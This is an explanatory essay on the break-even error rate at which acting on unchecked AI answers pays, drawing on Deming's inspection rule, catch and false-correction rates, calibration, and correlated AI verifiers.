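# What error rate would justify relying on AI answers without checking them

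## What an error rate measures and what it means to stop checking

A large language model is a program that writes answers in ordinary language. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and people use them to draft letters, summarise files, write software and ask about their health. Some of the output is wrong. Finding the errors takes time and often money, so checking stops being worthwhile once errors are rare enough, and how rare they must be depends on the task.

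To decide whether to rely on an AI answer without checking it, a person needs to know how often the model is wrong, how much harm a wrong answer would do, and how much trouble it would be to check. Suppose a model gets 99 in 100 requests right on each of three tasks: converting a cake recipe from cups to grams, finding a precedent with its citation for a brief that goes to court the next morning, and calculating the dose of a liquid medicine for a child of 14 kilograms. A wrong weight of flour spoils a cake. A citation to a case that does not exist can get the lawyer fined, though two minutes in a legal database would have exposed the error. A misplaced decimal point in the dose can put the child in hospital.

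The **loss per error** is the average harm when someone acts on a wrong output. The **checking cost** is the time or money it takes to check one output, and the two must be in the same units to be compared. The consultant Cook, in *Evaluating and lowering AI hallucination cost*, plots uses of AI on two similar axes. Pictures are low on both, since a glance is enough to check one and a bad one rarely hurts anybody. The uses to avoid are those where errors are serious and checking takes a lot of time or money.

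In practice, accuracy would also differ among the three requests. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) sorts real chatbot conversations by topic. The rate of **hallucination** (a statement by a model that is false or unsupported by its source but presented as fact) was about 18% in the group that included cooking, 36% in the medical group and 60% in mathematics. These rates are out of date because the conversations predate today's models, but an average over all topics would have hidden the differences between them.

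### Errors out of what

The error rate that matters to a user is the **residual error rate**, the share of outputs still wrong when someone acts on them, after any checks the system makes itself. The term comes from telecommunications, where Electropedia, the international dictionary of electrical terms, defines it as the share of transmitted elements that arrive wrong and that the error-control equipment fails to detect or correct (*residual error-rate*, 1991). If a model makes ten mistakes in a draft, then looks them up and corrects eight, only the other two count toward its residual error rate.

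An error can be an omission rather than a hallucination, as when a dosing answer leaves out a dangerous interaction but states nothing false. **Abstention**, in which a model declines to answer or passes the case to a person, is not an error, so two models with similar accuracy can have very different error rates. OpenAI ran two of its smaller 2025 models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, while o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports that gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% of the questions and o4-mini on 1%. The error rate also depends on whether abstentions are counted in the denominator. gpt-5-thinking-mini was wrong on 26% of all questions, but on about 54% of those it answered.

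People who ask for "accuracy" may mean different things. Besanson and Todeschini (2026), in *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life*, did not define the word in their questionnaire, and they concede that some respondents may have taken it to mean no errors at all while others allowed for small ones. They later defined it as reliability within a tolerance that depends on the stakes and the cost of correction. That is close to how people talk, but it makes the loss per error and the cost of correction part of the measure of accuracy, and a threshold can only be calculated if they are kept separate.

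### From claims to documents

An error rate also needs a unit. Testers may count wrong claims, answers with at least one wrong claim, or flawed documents. For a system that runs continuously, they may count errors per hour. For example, an agent that takes 200 actions an hour and gets one in a thousand wrong makes a mistake about every five hours.

How good a model looks depends on whether errors are counted per claim or per answer. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports that, on prompts where users had flagged factual errors, the model's individual claims were 33% less likely to be false than those of GPT-5.2, but its full answers were only 18% less likely to contain any error. For example, if each answer contains 20 claims and errors are independent, reducing the share of false claims by a third, from 6% to 4%, reduces the share of answers with at least one error only from 71% to 56%. The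 second share falls less because many answers that used to contain two errors now contain one and still count as flawed.

When errors are independent, meaning that a mistake in one claim doesn't change the chance of a mistake in another, the chance that a report of n claims contains at least one error is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the probability that any given claim is wrong. At a 1% error rate per claim, a 50-claim report has a 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%, chance of containing at least one error. To bring that chance down to 1%, the model could make no more than about one false claim in 5,000.

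Errors in the same document are seldom independent. A model that misreads a statute in its second paragraph will probably apply the misreading in the fifth. **Shared failure** is the name for errors that occur together because outputs, or checkers, have the same weakness. One way to put a number on it is to let each report have an error rate of its own, high for some reports and close to zero for others, with an average of 1%. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) derives the formula for repeated attempts at a problem, and it works equally well for errors. If the rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve over the numbers from 0 to 1, the chance of no error in n claims is B(α, β + n) / B(α, β). Here B is the beta function, α = s(1 − ρ)/ρ and β = (1 − s)(1 − ρ)/ρ, where s is the average error rate and ρ is the correlation between errors in the same report. With s at 1% and n at 50, the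 formula gives these results:

| Correlation between errors in one report | Chance of at least one error | Average number of errors in a flawed report |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 39% | 1.3 |
| 0.01 | 34% | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 16% | 3.1 |
| 0.5 | 4% | 11 |
| 1 (all claims right or all wrong) | 1% | 50 |

Every row averages half an error per report. Clustering lowers the chance that a given report is flawed but puts more errors in the flawed ones. So 39% is the cautious figure for someone who cares only whether a report contains an error.

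How strongly errors cluster seems to vary with the task. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, put newsroom-style questions about a set of documents to three AI tools. Only 12 of 40 responses contained hallucinations, but those usually contained several, about four each for Gemini and three for NotebookLM. The sample is small and the tools date from mid-2025. In *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), a collection of 4,000 Arabic answers, only 22% of the flawed answers had more than one error. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) finds no steady rise in errors towards the end of long outputs in its own data, although it cites earlier work that did. Mistakes also carry over between turns of a conversation. In *HalluHard* (2026), between about 4% and 20% of the wrong references in a model's first reply turned up again later, depending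 on the model.

Published figures rarely show how strongly errors within a response are correlated. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from 2025, shows that the model o3 got 12.7% of its claims wrong and made 7.7 correct claims per response. If errors were independent and responses were equally long, roughly 70% of responses would contain an error; OpenAI counted 22%. Clustering probably accounts for some of the gap, but the chart doesn't show how much, because the 12.7% includes minor errors and the 22% only major ones.

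The same error can also recur across documents. If an insurer uses one model to write a thousand letters and the model has one rule wrong, the errors may all arrive in the same week. The average error rate is no higher than if they had been spread out over time, but a firm that can handle ten scattered complaints may not be able to handle hundreds of identical ones.

Models used as checkers have the same problem. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) finds that every model it examined gave correlated verdicts when judging the same item repeatedly. By the usual survey-sampling formula, N verdicts with correlation ρ are equivalent to N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, ten verdicts are equivalent to fewer than two independent ones.

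### Severity, and the errors nobody notices

An error rate counts every error equally, however serious it is. Hagar and colleagues graded the errors in their study as mild, moderate or alarming. Half were moderate and 14% were alarming, including a claim that a TikTok ban would reciprocate China's own policy, which the cited document didn't say. The average loss per error accounts for seriousness but can still mislead. If 99 dosing errors cost $1 each and the hundredth costs $10,000, the average is about $101, though no single error costs close to that.

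Some errors are harmless because anyone would notice them. A parent who reads that a child should take 700 millilitres of syrup will not give that dose, but 14 millilitres looks reasonable even if the right answer is 7. Cook considers a language model's output "plausible by construction", so a model asked for the capital of Illinois might wrongly answer Chicago but would not answer Seattle. That is too strong as a rule, but it fits what Hagar and colleagues saw. The tools seldom got names or numbers wrong. More often they presented a senator's opinion as fact, or described a document's intended audience without support in the text. Hagar and colleagues think such errors are harder to spot than a wrong date. Two systems with equal error rates can therefore leave a user with very different numbers of unnoticed errors.

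A deliberate check will find some of these and miss others. The **catch rate** is the share of wrong outputs that a check finds. The **false correction rate** is the share of right outputs that a check turns into wrong ones, as when a tired reviewer changes a correct figure. If 20 of 1,000 answers are wrong, a reviewer with a catch rate of 80% and a false correction rate of 1% repairs 16 errors, misses 4 and introduces about 10, leaving about 14. If only 10 answers were wrong, the same reviewer would leave about 12 errors, which is worse than no review.

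### Four checking policies

**Unverified reliance** means acting on an output without checking that particular output. It can be a sensible policy or a careless one. **Overreliance** means accepting a wrong output when one could have found the error, and it is always a mistake. Two policies fall between checking everything and checking nothing, and industry used both long before language models.

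Checking every output gives each answer the most protection and takes the most work, but it can still miss errors. *AS 2315*, the audit sampling standard from the PCAOB, the board that oversees auditors of US public companies, warns that an auditor who examines every transaction may still miss a material misstatement by choosing the wrong procedure or failing to recognise the error.

Checking a random fraction of outputs to estimate the error rate of the rest is called **audit sampling**. The PCAOB accepts the resulting uncertainty when the cost and time of examining everything justify it, given the harm a wrong conclusion could do. Factories use a related method called acceptance sampling. *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, from the US standards agency NIST, describes its purpose as deciding whether to accept or reject a batch, and treats estimating the batch's quality as a separate aim. It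 traces the method's early use to bullet testing in the Second World War, when firing every bullet would have left none to ship and firing none risked malfunctions in battle. Both methods leave the outputs outside the sample unchecked, so a law firm that checks 5% of its citations learns something about its error rate but still relies on the other 95% without verifying them.

*Checking only the doubtful cases* requires some signal of doubt. The model may abstain or state how confident it is. Stated confidence helps only if the model has good **calibration**, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. About 90% of the answers a well-calibrated model gives at 90% confidence are correct. Errors the model makes with high confidence still go unchecked. An institution can also choose cases by their stakes, as auditors do when they individually examine any item large enough to cause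 a material misstatement by itself and sample the rest.

If nobody checks the answers, the evidence that the error rate is low enough must come from elsewhere, such as tests before the system went into use or complaints afterwards.

An institution can move between these policies. Harold Dodge, who helped popularise acceptance sampling, wrote in 1942 that the amount of inspection should increase with the importance of the characteristic inspected and decrease as observed quality improves.

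### Three standards of comparison

Anyone deciding whether to stop checking AI answers needs a threshold for the residual error rate. One possible threshold is zero, which rules out unchecked use while any errors remain. Applying it doesn't require estimating the harm from errors or the burden of checking, but testing cannot easily establish that an error rate is exactly zero.

The **human baseline** is the error rate of the people who would otherwise do the task. To compare it with the AI's error rate, both have to be measured on the same cases and in the same unit, and the human rate has to count only the errors that remain after the review that person's work normally gets.

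The remaining candidate is the **break-even error rate**, the residual error rate at which checking an output and not checking it have the same expected cost. In the simplest case, where the check is perfect, it equals the cost of checking divided by the loss per error. It doesn't require a comparison with human performance, but someone has to put a price on the harm.

These standards can give different results for the same system. A model that gets 1% of citations wrong meets the human baseline if paralegals get 3% wrong. But if checking a citation costs $5 and a false one costs $5,000, the break-even error rate is 0.1%, and the model's error rate is ten times that.

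## Theory: the error rate at which checking stops paying

The break-even error rate equals the checking cost divided by the loss per error only when the check is perfect. Real reviewers miss errors and occasionally change a right answer to a wrong one, so a usable rule must also include the catch rate and the false correction rate.

### Deriving the rule

Let p be the share of answers that are wrong when they reach the user, L the loss per error, c the checking cost, d the catch rate and f the false correction rate. A user who never checks loses pL per answer on average.

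A user who checks pays c every time and still ends up with some errors. The check misses a share 1 − d of the wrong answers, which leaves p(1 − d), and it spoils a share f of the right ones, which adds (1 − p)f. The expected cost per answer is

c + [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)f]L.

Checking pays when this comes to less than pL, which is the same as

[pd − (1 − p)f]L > c.

The expression in brackets is the net number of errors removed per answer checked. Setting the two sides equal and solving for p gives the break-even error rate:

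p* = (c/L + f) / (d + f).

Suppose a check costs $2, an error costs $500, and the reviewer finds 80% of errors without ever spoiling a right answer. The break-even rate is 0.004/0.8, or 0.5%. If the same reviewer also turns 1 right answer in 100 into a wrong one, the break-even rate rises to 0.014/0.81, or about 1.7%. This small false correction rate has a large effect because nearly all the answers are already right, so the reviewer has far more chances to spoil an answer than to repair one.

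This is also why even a free check can do harm. When c is zero, the formula reduces to f/(d + f), and the break-even rate cannot fall below that, however large the loss per error. For a reviewer who catches 70% of errors (d) and wrongly changes 1% of correct answers (f), the break-even rate is 1.4%, so checking a model that is wrong 1% of the time would add more errors than it removed. Where errors are rare and dangerous, the remedy is a more careful check, because more checking by the same reviewer makes things worse.

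Sometimes, though, rejecting a right answer doesn't cause an error, and a person or program only has to redo the answer. If redoing it costs R, the break-even rate becomes (c + fR)/(dL + fR). *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the programs that grade answers during model training, suggests that false rejections are common. In one audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct, mostly with unusual formatting, notation or language. In another test, on mathematics problems, a rule-based checker wrongly rejected 10.4% and let no wrong answer through. If every false rejection led to a $500 error, a free checker with those error rates would be worth using only on a model that was wrong more than 9% of the time. If each false rejection cost only $1 to redo, the break-even rate would be about 0.02%.

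A user can also choose between checks of different strength. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026), a mathematical model of AI agents working in sequence, finds that a stronger check is worthwhile when its extra cost is no more than the losses avoided by catching more errors. Suppose skimming an answer costs $1 and finds 60% of errors, a close reading costs $6 and finds 90%, and an error costs $500. Skimming is worthwhile above an error rate of 0.33%, but a close reading is worth the extra $5 only above 3.3%.

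In that model, a check removes only the errors an agent inherited from an earlier step, so even a perfect check has limited value when most errors arise in the agent's own work. Similarly, legal research software that confirms that every cited case exists cannot detect when a brief misstates what a case decided. If a quarter of the errors are invented cases, the software can catch at most 25% of all errors.

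### Deming's all-or-none rule

The statistician W. Edwards Deming set out the simple version of this formula for manufacturers in his 1986 book *Out of the Crisis*, and SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) summarises it. Let k₁ be the cost of inspecting one incoming part and k₂ the cost of repairing a finished product that contains a bad one. The cheapest policy is to inspect nothing if the share of defective parts is below k₁/k₂, and to inspect everything if it is above.

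One of Deming's examples is a television maker that paid $0.30 to test each integrated circuit and $30 to repair a set with a bad one, so the break-even rate was 1%. Only 0.015% of the circuits were defective, yet the company tested them all. This wasted almost 30 cents per circuit, or nearly $18 per television, since each set had 60 circuits. A department store in another example had the opposite problem. Inspecting a transaction cost $0.25 and correcting a mistake later cost $500, so the break-even rate was 0.05%. The actual rate of mistakes was 0.1%, and even at that low rate, inspecting every transaction was cheaper.

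Deming's rule assumes that the factory tests every finished product, that a bad part always makes the product fail, and that replacement parts are available. A bad part therefore costs the factory a repair but never reaches a customer. Many AI answers get no such final test. A false citation in a court filing, for example, may go unnoticed until the judge checks it. Deming's comparison also leaves out the cost of a replacement part, because the factory pays it whether it finds the bad part early or late. But an AI user who misses an error doesn't spend any time fixing it, so if fixing an error takes r dollars' worth of work, catching it saves only L − r.

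The rule also requires a stable process. SPC for Excel warns that "no inspection" still means inspecting enough to know that the supplier's defect rate is under statistical control. An AI model's error rate can change when its developer updates the model or when users start asking harder questions, and a user who has stopped checking altogether will notice the change late.

Deming's formula has no term for inspectors who miss failures. *A Criterion for the Economic Application of Imperfect Inspections*, an older letter in *Operations Research*, gives a decision rule for that case, combining the penalty costs with the likelihood of detecting an existing failure.

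### Four tasks

The table applies the full formula to four tasks. All the inputs are assumptions except the loss from an error in a clinical note. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, suggest that such an error probably costs more than $100, and the table uses $100.

| Task | Checking cost | Loss per error | Catch rate | False correction rate | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
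| Converting a cake recipe to grams | $0.30 (one minute) | $10 | 90% | 0 | 3.3% |
| Writing up a patient's visit | $4 (two minutes of a doctor's time) | $100 | 80% | 0.5% | 5.6% |
| Citing a case in a court brief | $5 (two minutes of a lawyer's time) | $5,000 | 95% | 0 | 0.11% |
| Calculating a child's dose | $2 (two minutes of a pharmacist's time) | $20,000 | 95% | 0.1% | 0.12% |

The clinical note has a more lenient threshold than the cake because a doctor's time is expensive and $100 is a low estimate of the cost of an error that may stay in a patient's record for years. If an error costs $1,000, the threshold falls to 1.1%.

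The dose has almost the same break-even error rate as the citation, although an error costs four times as much and the check costs less. The false correction rate explains nearly all of why the dose's rate isn't lower. If the pharmacist never changed a right dose to a wrong one, the break-even rate would be 0.01%, about a tenth of the figure in the table. For a dangerous task like this one, it may be worth requiring a second check before anyone overrides the AI's answer.

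### Whether to use the AI at all

The break-even rate compares a checked AI answer with an unchecked one. Both may be worse than doing the task without AI. Suppose a person makes errors at rate h, the human baseline, and spends H dollars' worth of time on each task, while the AI costs almost nothing to run. Unchecked AI is cheaper than the person when

p < h + H/L.

Suppose a 20-minute translation costs $10 to do by hand and the human error rate is 2%. If an error costs $100, relying on unchecked AI is cheaper as long as its error rate is below 12%, because the time saved makes up for the extra mistakes. If an error costs $10,000, the limit falls to 2.1%. As errors become more expensive, the time saved matters less, and the AI has to be about as accurate as the person.

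A system can pass one of these tests and fail the other, so the user has to compare all the options. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) reports results for one clinician reading 38 sets of chest X-rays. A reading counted as right only if it matched the experts on all 14 conditions. The clinician alone got 17 right and took 172.5 seconds per case. The AI alone got 14 right in negligible time. With the AI's output, the clinician got 15 right and took 116.8 seconds per case.

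If a wrong reading does less harm than the loss of about 36 minutes of the clinician's time, those figures favor sending out the AI's reading unchecked. If it does more harm, they favor having the clinician work alone. Checking the AI's reading is never the best option, because it takes two-thirds as long as a fresh reading and corrects only one of the 24 cases the AI got wrong. The differences amount to a few cases and the marking is very strict, so this is weak evidence about radiology in general. But it shows that AI with human review can be worse than both alternatives.

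A user can also ignore an answer. *AI-Augmented Research* (Kuhle, 2026) models readers who can ignore, verify or trust a research paper. Suppose a correct result is worth $100 to a reader, an incorrect one does $900 of damage, and a check costs $45. Readers do best to ignore a paper with less than a 45% chance of being right, verify one between 45% and 95%, and trust one above 95%. The 95% limit corresponds to an error rate of 5%, which is c/L ($45/$900).

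In Kuhle's model, cheaper writing produces more papers while the time available for reading stays fixed, so the opportunity cost of each check rises. Once a check costs $90, nobody verifies anything, and readers trust every paper with at least a 90% chance of being right. They accept twice the error rate they did before, though errors do as much damage as ever. A high break-even rate can therefore mean either that errors are harmless or that checking is too expensive. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that the second case will become more common. It argues that the cost of automating work is falling fast while the cost of verifying it rises with the scarcity of experts, and that firms will deploy unverified work and let hidden risks build up rather than slow down.

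### Putting a price on a mistake

The loss per error is usually the hardest number to estimate. Zellinger and Thomson define the price of an error as the amount a user would pay to avoid one. They price delay and abstention the same way, so the total cost of a question is the cost of running the model, plus the price of the delay, plus the price of an error if the answer is wrong or the price of an abstention if the model doesn't answer.

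The cost of checking should include delay. If waiting costs $1 a minute, ten minutes in a queue adds $10 to the cost of a review, on top of the reviewer's pay. Abstention, where the model passes a case to a person instead of answering, has its own threshold. If passing a case on costs $5 and an error costs $100, the model should answer only when its chance of being wrong is below 5%.

For medical diagnosis, Zellinger and Thomson estimate the cost of an error from malpractice lawsuits. They assume that a suit costs $500,000 on average, that a doctor faces one suit per 100,000 diagnoses, that two-thirds of suits follow a genuine error, and that about 1 in 100 diagnoses is wrong. Under these assumptions, one error in 1,500 leads to a suit, so the expected cost of an error is $333. Elsewhere they use a range of $100 to $1,000. The method is easy to apply in other industries, but it measures only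 what errors cost the doctor or the insurer, while most of the harm from a wrong diagnosis falls on the patient.

Their experiments suggest paying for a better model as an alternative to checking. They tested six models, all now old, on 500 of the hardest problems in MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. Models that reasoned at length before answering cost 10 to 100 times as much per question as the others. If delay cost nothing, they were still the better choice when a mistake cost more than 20 cents. Similarly, in everyday work where an error costs $100, a model that cuts the error rate from 2% to 1% saves $1 per answer, while even the expensive models in the study cost no more than about 10 cents per question. Human review would have to be very cheap to compete, although a user can pay for both.

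### Deciding answer by answer

Deming's rule treats every part from a supplier alike, but AI answers often come with some sign of how doubtful they are. A user can save a lot of effort by checking only the doubtful ones.

*On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) describes the optimal rule for pattern-recognition systems that may decline to classify an input. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule for the case where an error costs 1 and declining costs c. The system should decline when the probability of the most likely answer is 1 − c or less. When some errors cost more than others, as in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021), the system should answer only if its expected loss on that input is less than the cost of declining. If declining means sending the case to a perfect checker, the threshold is again c/L, but it now applies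 to the chance that this particular answer is wrong.

Suppose an error costs $100, a perfect check costs $2, and 10 of 1,000 answers are wrong. The average error rate of 1% is below the break-even rate of 2%, so a user who knows only the average will check nothing and lose $1,000. Checking everything would cost $2,000. But suppose the model can flag 100 doubtful answers with a 9.1% error rate, leaving 900 with an error rate of 0.1%. Checking only the doubtful answers costs $200 and the errors among the rest cost $90, for a total of $290.

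Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) extend this in *When to Trust the Cheap Check* to systems that can also reject an answer and try again. They distinguish a weak check, which quickly gives each answer a score between 0 and 1, from a strong check, such as inspection by an expert, whose verdict they treat as final. They prove that if the score is calibrated, at least one optimal policy uses two thresholds. The system rejects answers that score below the lower one, accepts those above the upper one and sends the rest to the strong check.

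The thresholds come from comparing the expected costs of accepting, rejecting and checking an answer. If accepting a wrong answer costs L and discarding a right one costs K, then for an answer with score w, accepting has an expected cost of (1 − w)L and rejecting has an expected cost of wK. The strong check costs c. So the system should accept when w is above 1 − c/L and reject when w is below c/K. With a $2 check, a $500 loss from a wrong answer and a $20 loss from discarding a right one, it accepts above 99.6%, rejects below 10% and checks the rest. If the check costs more than LK/(L + K), which is $19.23 here, the system never checks. Kuhle's readers stop verifying at the same limit.

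Calibration alone does not make a score useful. A model that is right 99% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 99% is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help the user find the errors. In the example with 1,000 answers, that user still loses $1,000. A model that gives 100 answers a score of 90.9% and 900 a score of 99.9% is equally well calibrated and reduces the cost to $290. Useful scores must also often be close to 0 or 1, a property Kiyani and colleagues call sharpness. The expected cost under the best policy is the average, over all answers, of the smallest of c, (1 − w)L and wK. That average is low when most scores are near 0 or 1, and close to the cost of checking every answer when most are in the middle.

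Their experiments fit this. They used an online version of the policy, which adjusts the thresholds as results come in. In Sudoku puzzles, where the weak scores were sharp, the system solved 43.1% of puzzles with 2.87 strong checks per puzzle, while checking every step solved 44.2% with 5.32. On the hardest mathematics problems, where the weak scores were less sharp, the system saved a smaller share of the checks and lost more accuracy, reaching 60% with about 2 strong checks per problem, against 63.5% with 2.8.

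*Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a study of satellite and aerial image classification, shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities it uses contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of data. Suppose the answers a model gives with 99.7% confidence are right only 98% of the time. If a check costs $2 and a wrong answer costs $500, a user following the rule would accept these answers without checking, losing an average of $10 on each to save $2. A model that is overconfident about law but not cooking would need a stricter threshold for legal questions.

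### When the checker does not pay for the errors

The formula has a single checking cost, c, and a single loss, L, but in an organisation the employee does the checking and the employer bears most of the loss. Suppose a check costs $2 of effort, and an undetected error costs the employee $50 in embarrassment and the firm $2,000. The employee's break-even rate is 4% and the firm's is 0.1%. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, the employee will stop checking, without being lazy or mistaken about the AI, even though the firm would be better off if the checks continued.

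Huang and colleagues model this conflict. A worker decides whether to hand a task to the AI and how much effort to put into checking the result. If the worker finds an error, they redo the task themselves. The institution has its own gains from success and losses from failure, but only part of the worker's effort counts against it. In the model's illustrative example, the institution has nearly twice as much at stake as the worker, and 30% of the worker's effort counts against the institution. For any given check, the worker's break-even error rate is between 6 and 11 times the institution's, depending on how long it takes to redo a task.

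The worker's best choice is always one of three options: doing the task by hand, delegating it and checking the result, or delegating it without checking. Because the worker's payoff is proportional to the share of work delegated, the worker does best by delegating either everything or nothing. A small change in the AI or in the worker's skill can therefore change behaviour suddenly. Oversight may look steady for months and then largely disappear after a modest upgrade to the AI.

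Better AI can lower the quality of the work. In an illustrative example, workers succeed 75% of the time and the AI 65%, and workers who are quick at the task do it by hand. Raising the AI's success rate to 70% leads some of them to delegate. Those who are poor at spotting AI errors don't verify its answers, so their success rate falls from 75% to 70%. These workers gain by saving effort, but the institution is worse off. A small improvement in a worker's ability to verify can also lower quality, by leading them to delegate before they are good enough at catching errors.

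Huang and colleagues consider several remedies. Giving workers a larger share of the gains from success helps some of them but not others. Paying workers to verify makes more of them do so, provided the institution can observe verification. This is hard to observe in practice because a reviewer who clicks "approve" after reading closely leaves the same record as one who clicks without reading.

### AI checkers that fail together with the system they check

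An AI checker may cost a few cents, while a person costs several dollars. With an AI checker, c almost drops out of the formula, and the decision depends on the catch rate and the false correction rate. Both are hard to predict from a checker's general accuracy, because it may be weak on the same kinds of questions as the model it checks.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the relevant formula. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, both accept the same false claim at a rate of

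p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two models have error rates of 10% and 5%, the chance that both are wrong on the same question is 0.5% if their errors are independent and can be as high as 5% if they are not. With independent errors, disagreement between the models exposes 90% of the stronger one's errors. That share falls to about 57% at a correlation of 0.25 and to zero in the worst case.

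Choosing a checker from another developer may do little to prevent both models from accepting the same false claim. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 open models, reading each model's verdict from its internal activations. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the activations, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Each model's accuracy mattered more than its origin.

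Running the same checker several times brings diminishing returns. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, models a system that releases an answer only if every check in a series accepts it. In the main example, half the answers start out wrong, each check catches 70% of errors on average, and the correlation between two verdicts on the same error is 0.3. If the checks were independent, 99.8% of the answers that passed five of them would be right. With the correlation, the figure is 95.3%, or about 20 times as many errors.

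The reason is that an error that gets past the first check is likely to be one the checker finds hard to detect. In this example, the first check catches 70% of the errors, the second 49% of those that remain, the third 38% and the tenth only 14%. If the checker can never detect some errors, accuracy has a limit however many checks are run. A model that is right 90% of the time cannot get above 97.8% if its checker can never detect a fifth of its errors. Han cites a measurement across 14 open models in which the models missed 64.5% of their own errors when checking themselves, but caught the same errors in someone else's text.

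Extra checks can also do harm. If a checker tends to reject certain right answers, such as correct but unusual code, a long series of checks will throw out almost all the right answers and leave mainly the errors it misses every time. Han finds that this can happen even when the first check clearly helps.

Agreement among several AI workers is an unreliable sign that an answer is correct, for the same reason. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Krishnamaneni, 2026) models nine workers voting on a yes-or-no question. Each is normally wrong 20% of the time, but in 10% of cases they all rely on the same bad evidence and each is wrong 80% of the time. The majority is wrong in 11.57% of cases. If a verifier is normally wrong only 2% of the time but always fails when the evidence is bad, letting it decide every case raises the error rate to 11.80%,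 so checking everything is worse than checking nothing, even if checking is free.

Which cases to send to a reliable verifier first depends on how often the workers are wrong when the evidence is bad. In the first scenario, close votes are the right choice. But if the workers are wrong 90% of the time when the evidence is bad, 24% of unanimous verdicts are wrong, and it is better to check those first.

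Checking an answer against the published literature can fail in the same way if AI wrote much of that literature. In another part of Kuhle's model, careful papers are each right 80% of the time, independently of one another, while papers written with the same AI all repeat its answer. Once AI-written papers exceed 37.5% of the total, the majority view is wrong whenever the AI is wrong.

Han recommends making checkers less correlated by changing the model family, the medium or the source of evidence. Given what Gorbett and colleagues found, changing the source of evidence looks most promising. Running the code or looking up the citation in a database adds information the first model did not have, whereas another language model may have learned the same mistake from the same text.

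### Losses that do not average out

The formula minimises average cost, which suits a user who faces many small losses. It can be a bad guide when one error could ruin someone. Suppose a person with savings of $100,000 faces a possible loss of $90,000, and a perfect check costs $9. Under the formula, the break-even error rate is 1 in 10,000.

Decision theory usually handles this with risk aversion, by measuring outcomes in utility, which falls faster as wealth runs out. If utility is the logarithm of wealth, a common choice, the break-even rate drops to about 1 in 26,000. Increasing the possible loss by just 11%, to $99,900, lowers the rate to about 1 in 77,000. As the loss approaches everything the person has, the break-even rate goes to zero. However, the answer depends on the utility function, and few people could say what theirs is.

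A rare disaster becomes more likely the more often an agent acts. An agent that takes 200 actions an hour for 2,000 hours a year takes 400,000 actions. If each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing something irreversible, such as deleting the only copy of a database, the chance of at least one such event in a year is 33%. To keep that chance below 1%, the rate per action would have to be about 1 in 40 million. The average of past losses would not show whether an agent meets that rate, because the disaster may not have happened yet.

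Limiting the loss from each error is often easier than reaching such rates. A shop might let an AI system approve refunds of up to $50 and send larger ones to a person. If checking a refund costs $1, the break-even error rate for the refunds the AI handles is at least 2%. Backups and delayed payments also limit losses by making errors reversible. A cap on each refund does not limit the total loss when the same error affects many refunds. One misread rule applied to 1,000 refunds can still cost $50,000, so the shop also needs a daily limit.

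### Harm to people who did not choose the risk

People deciding whether to check an AI's answer tend to count only their own losses. If a diagnostic error costs a clinic $333 and a $10 check finds every error, the clinic should stop checking once the AI is wrong less than 3% of the time. If the calculation instead uses an average harm to the patient of $10,000, the break-even rate is 0.1%. Both calculations are correct, but the clinic's omits the harm to patients.

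Including the patient's loss in L corrects the calculation but leaves an objection about fairness. The clinic keeps the money it saves by not checking, while patients bear the added risk, usually without knowing about it. Compensation partly meets this objection when the harm is financial, but does much less when a patient has died.

Another reply is to set a fixed limit on the chance of harm. An institution might decide that unchecked AI answers must not expose any patient to more than a 1-in-10,000 chance of serious injury, however much time they save. This protects individuals from having their safety traded for many small gains to others, and it doesn't require putting a price on an injury.

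The case against fixed limits on error rates is that they implicitly put a price on errors. Zellinger and Thomson prove that, under certain regularity conditions, choosing a system by pricing its errors is equivalent to choosing it by capping them. If a perfect check costs $2, a hospital that insists on checking unless the error rate is below 0.1% is acting as if an error cost $2,000. That may be too low for an error in a medication dose. At the same error rate, checking an appointment reminder, where an error might cost $20, would mean spending $2 to avoid an expected loss of 2 cents. Sensible limits would therefore differ by task, and setting them requires at least a rough estimate of the harm an error would do.

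Kiyani and colleagues cap the share of the model's wrong answers that the system accepts without a strong check, so the number of errors that reach users still depends on how often the model is wrong. With a cap of 5% and a model that is wrong 2% of the time, at most 0.1% of all answers are errors accepted without a strong check. If harder questions push the model's error rate to 10%, that figure can rise fivefold to 0.5% while the system still meets its cap.

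### When nobody knows the loss

Baudin (2017), in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives*, calls Deming's formula "simple and logically unimpeachable" except that the cost of accepting a defective part is hard to assess, because most of it is damage to the company's reputation. A law firm that files an invented citation has the same difficulty, since it knows the amount of the fine but not how many clients it lost.

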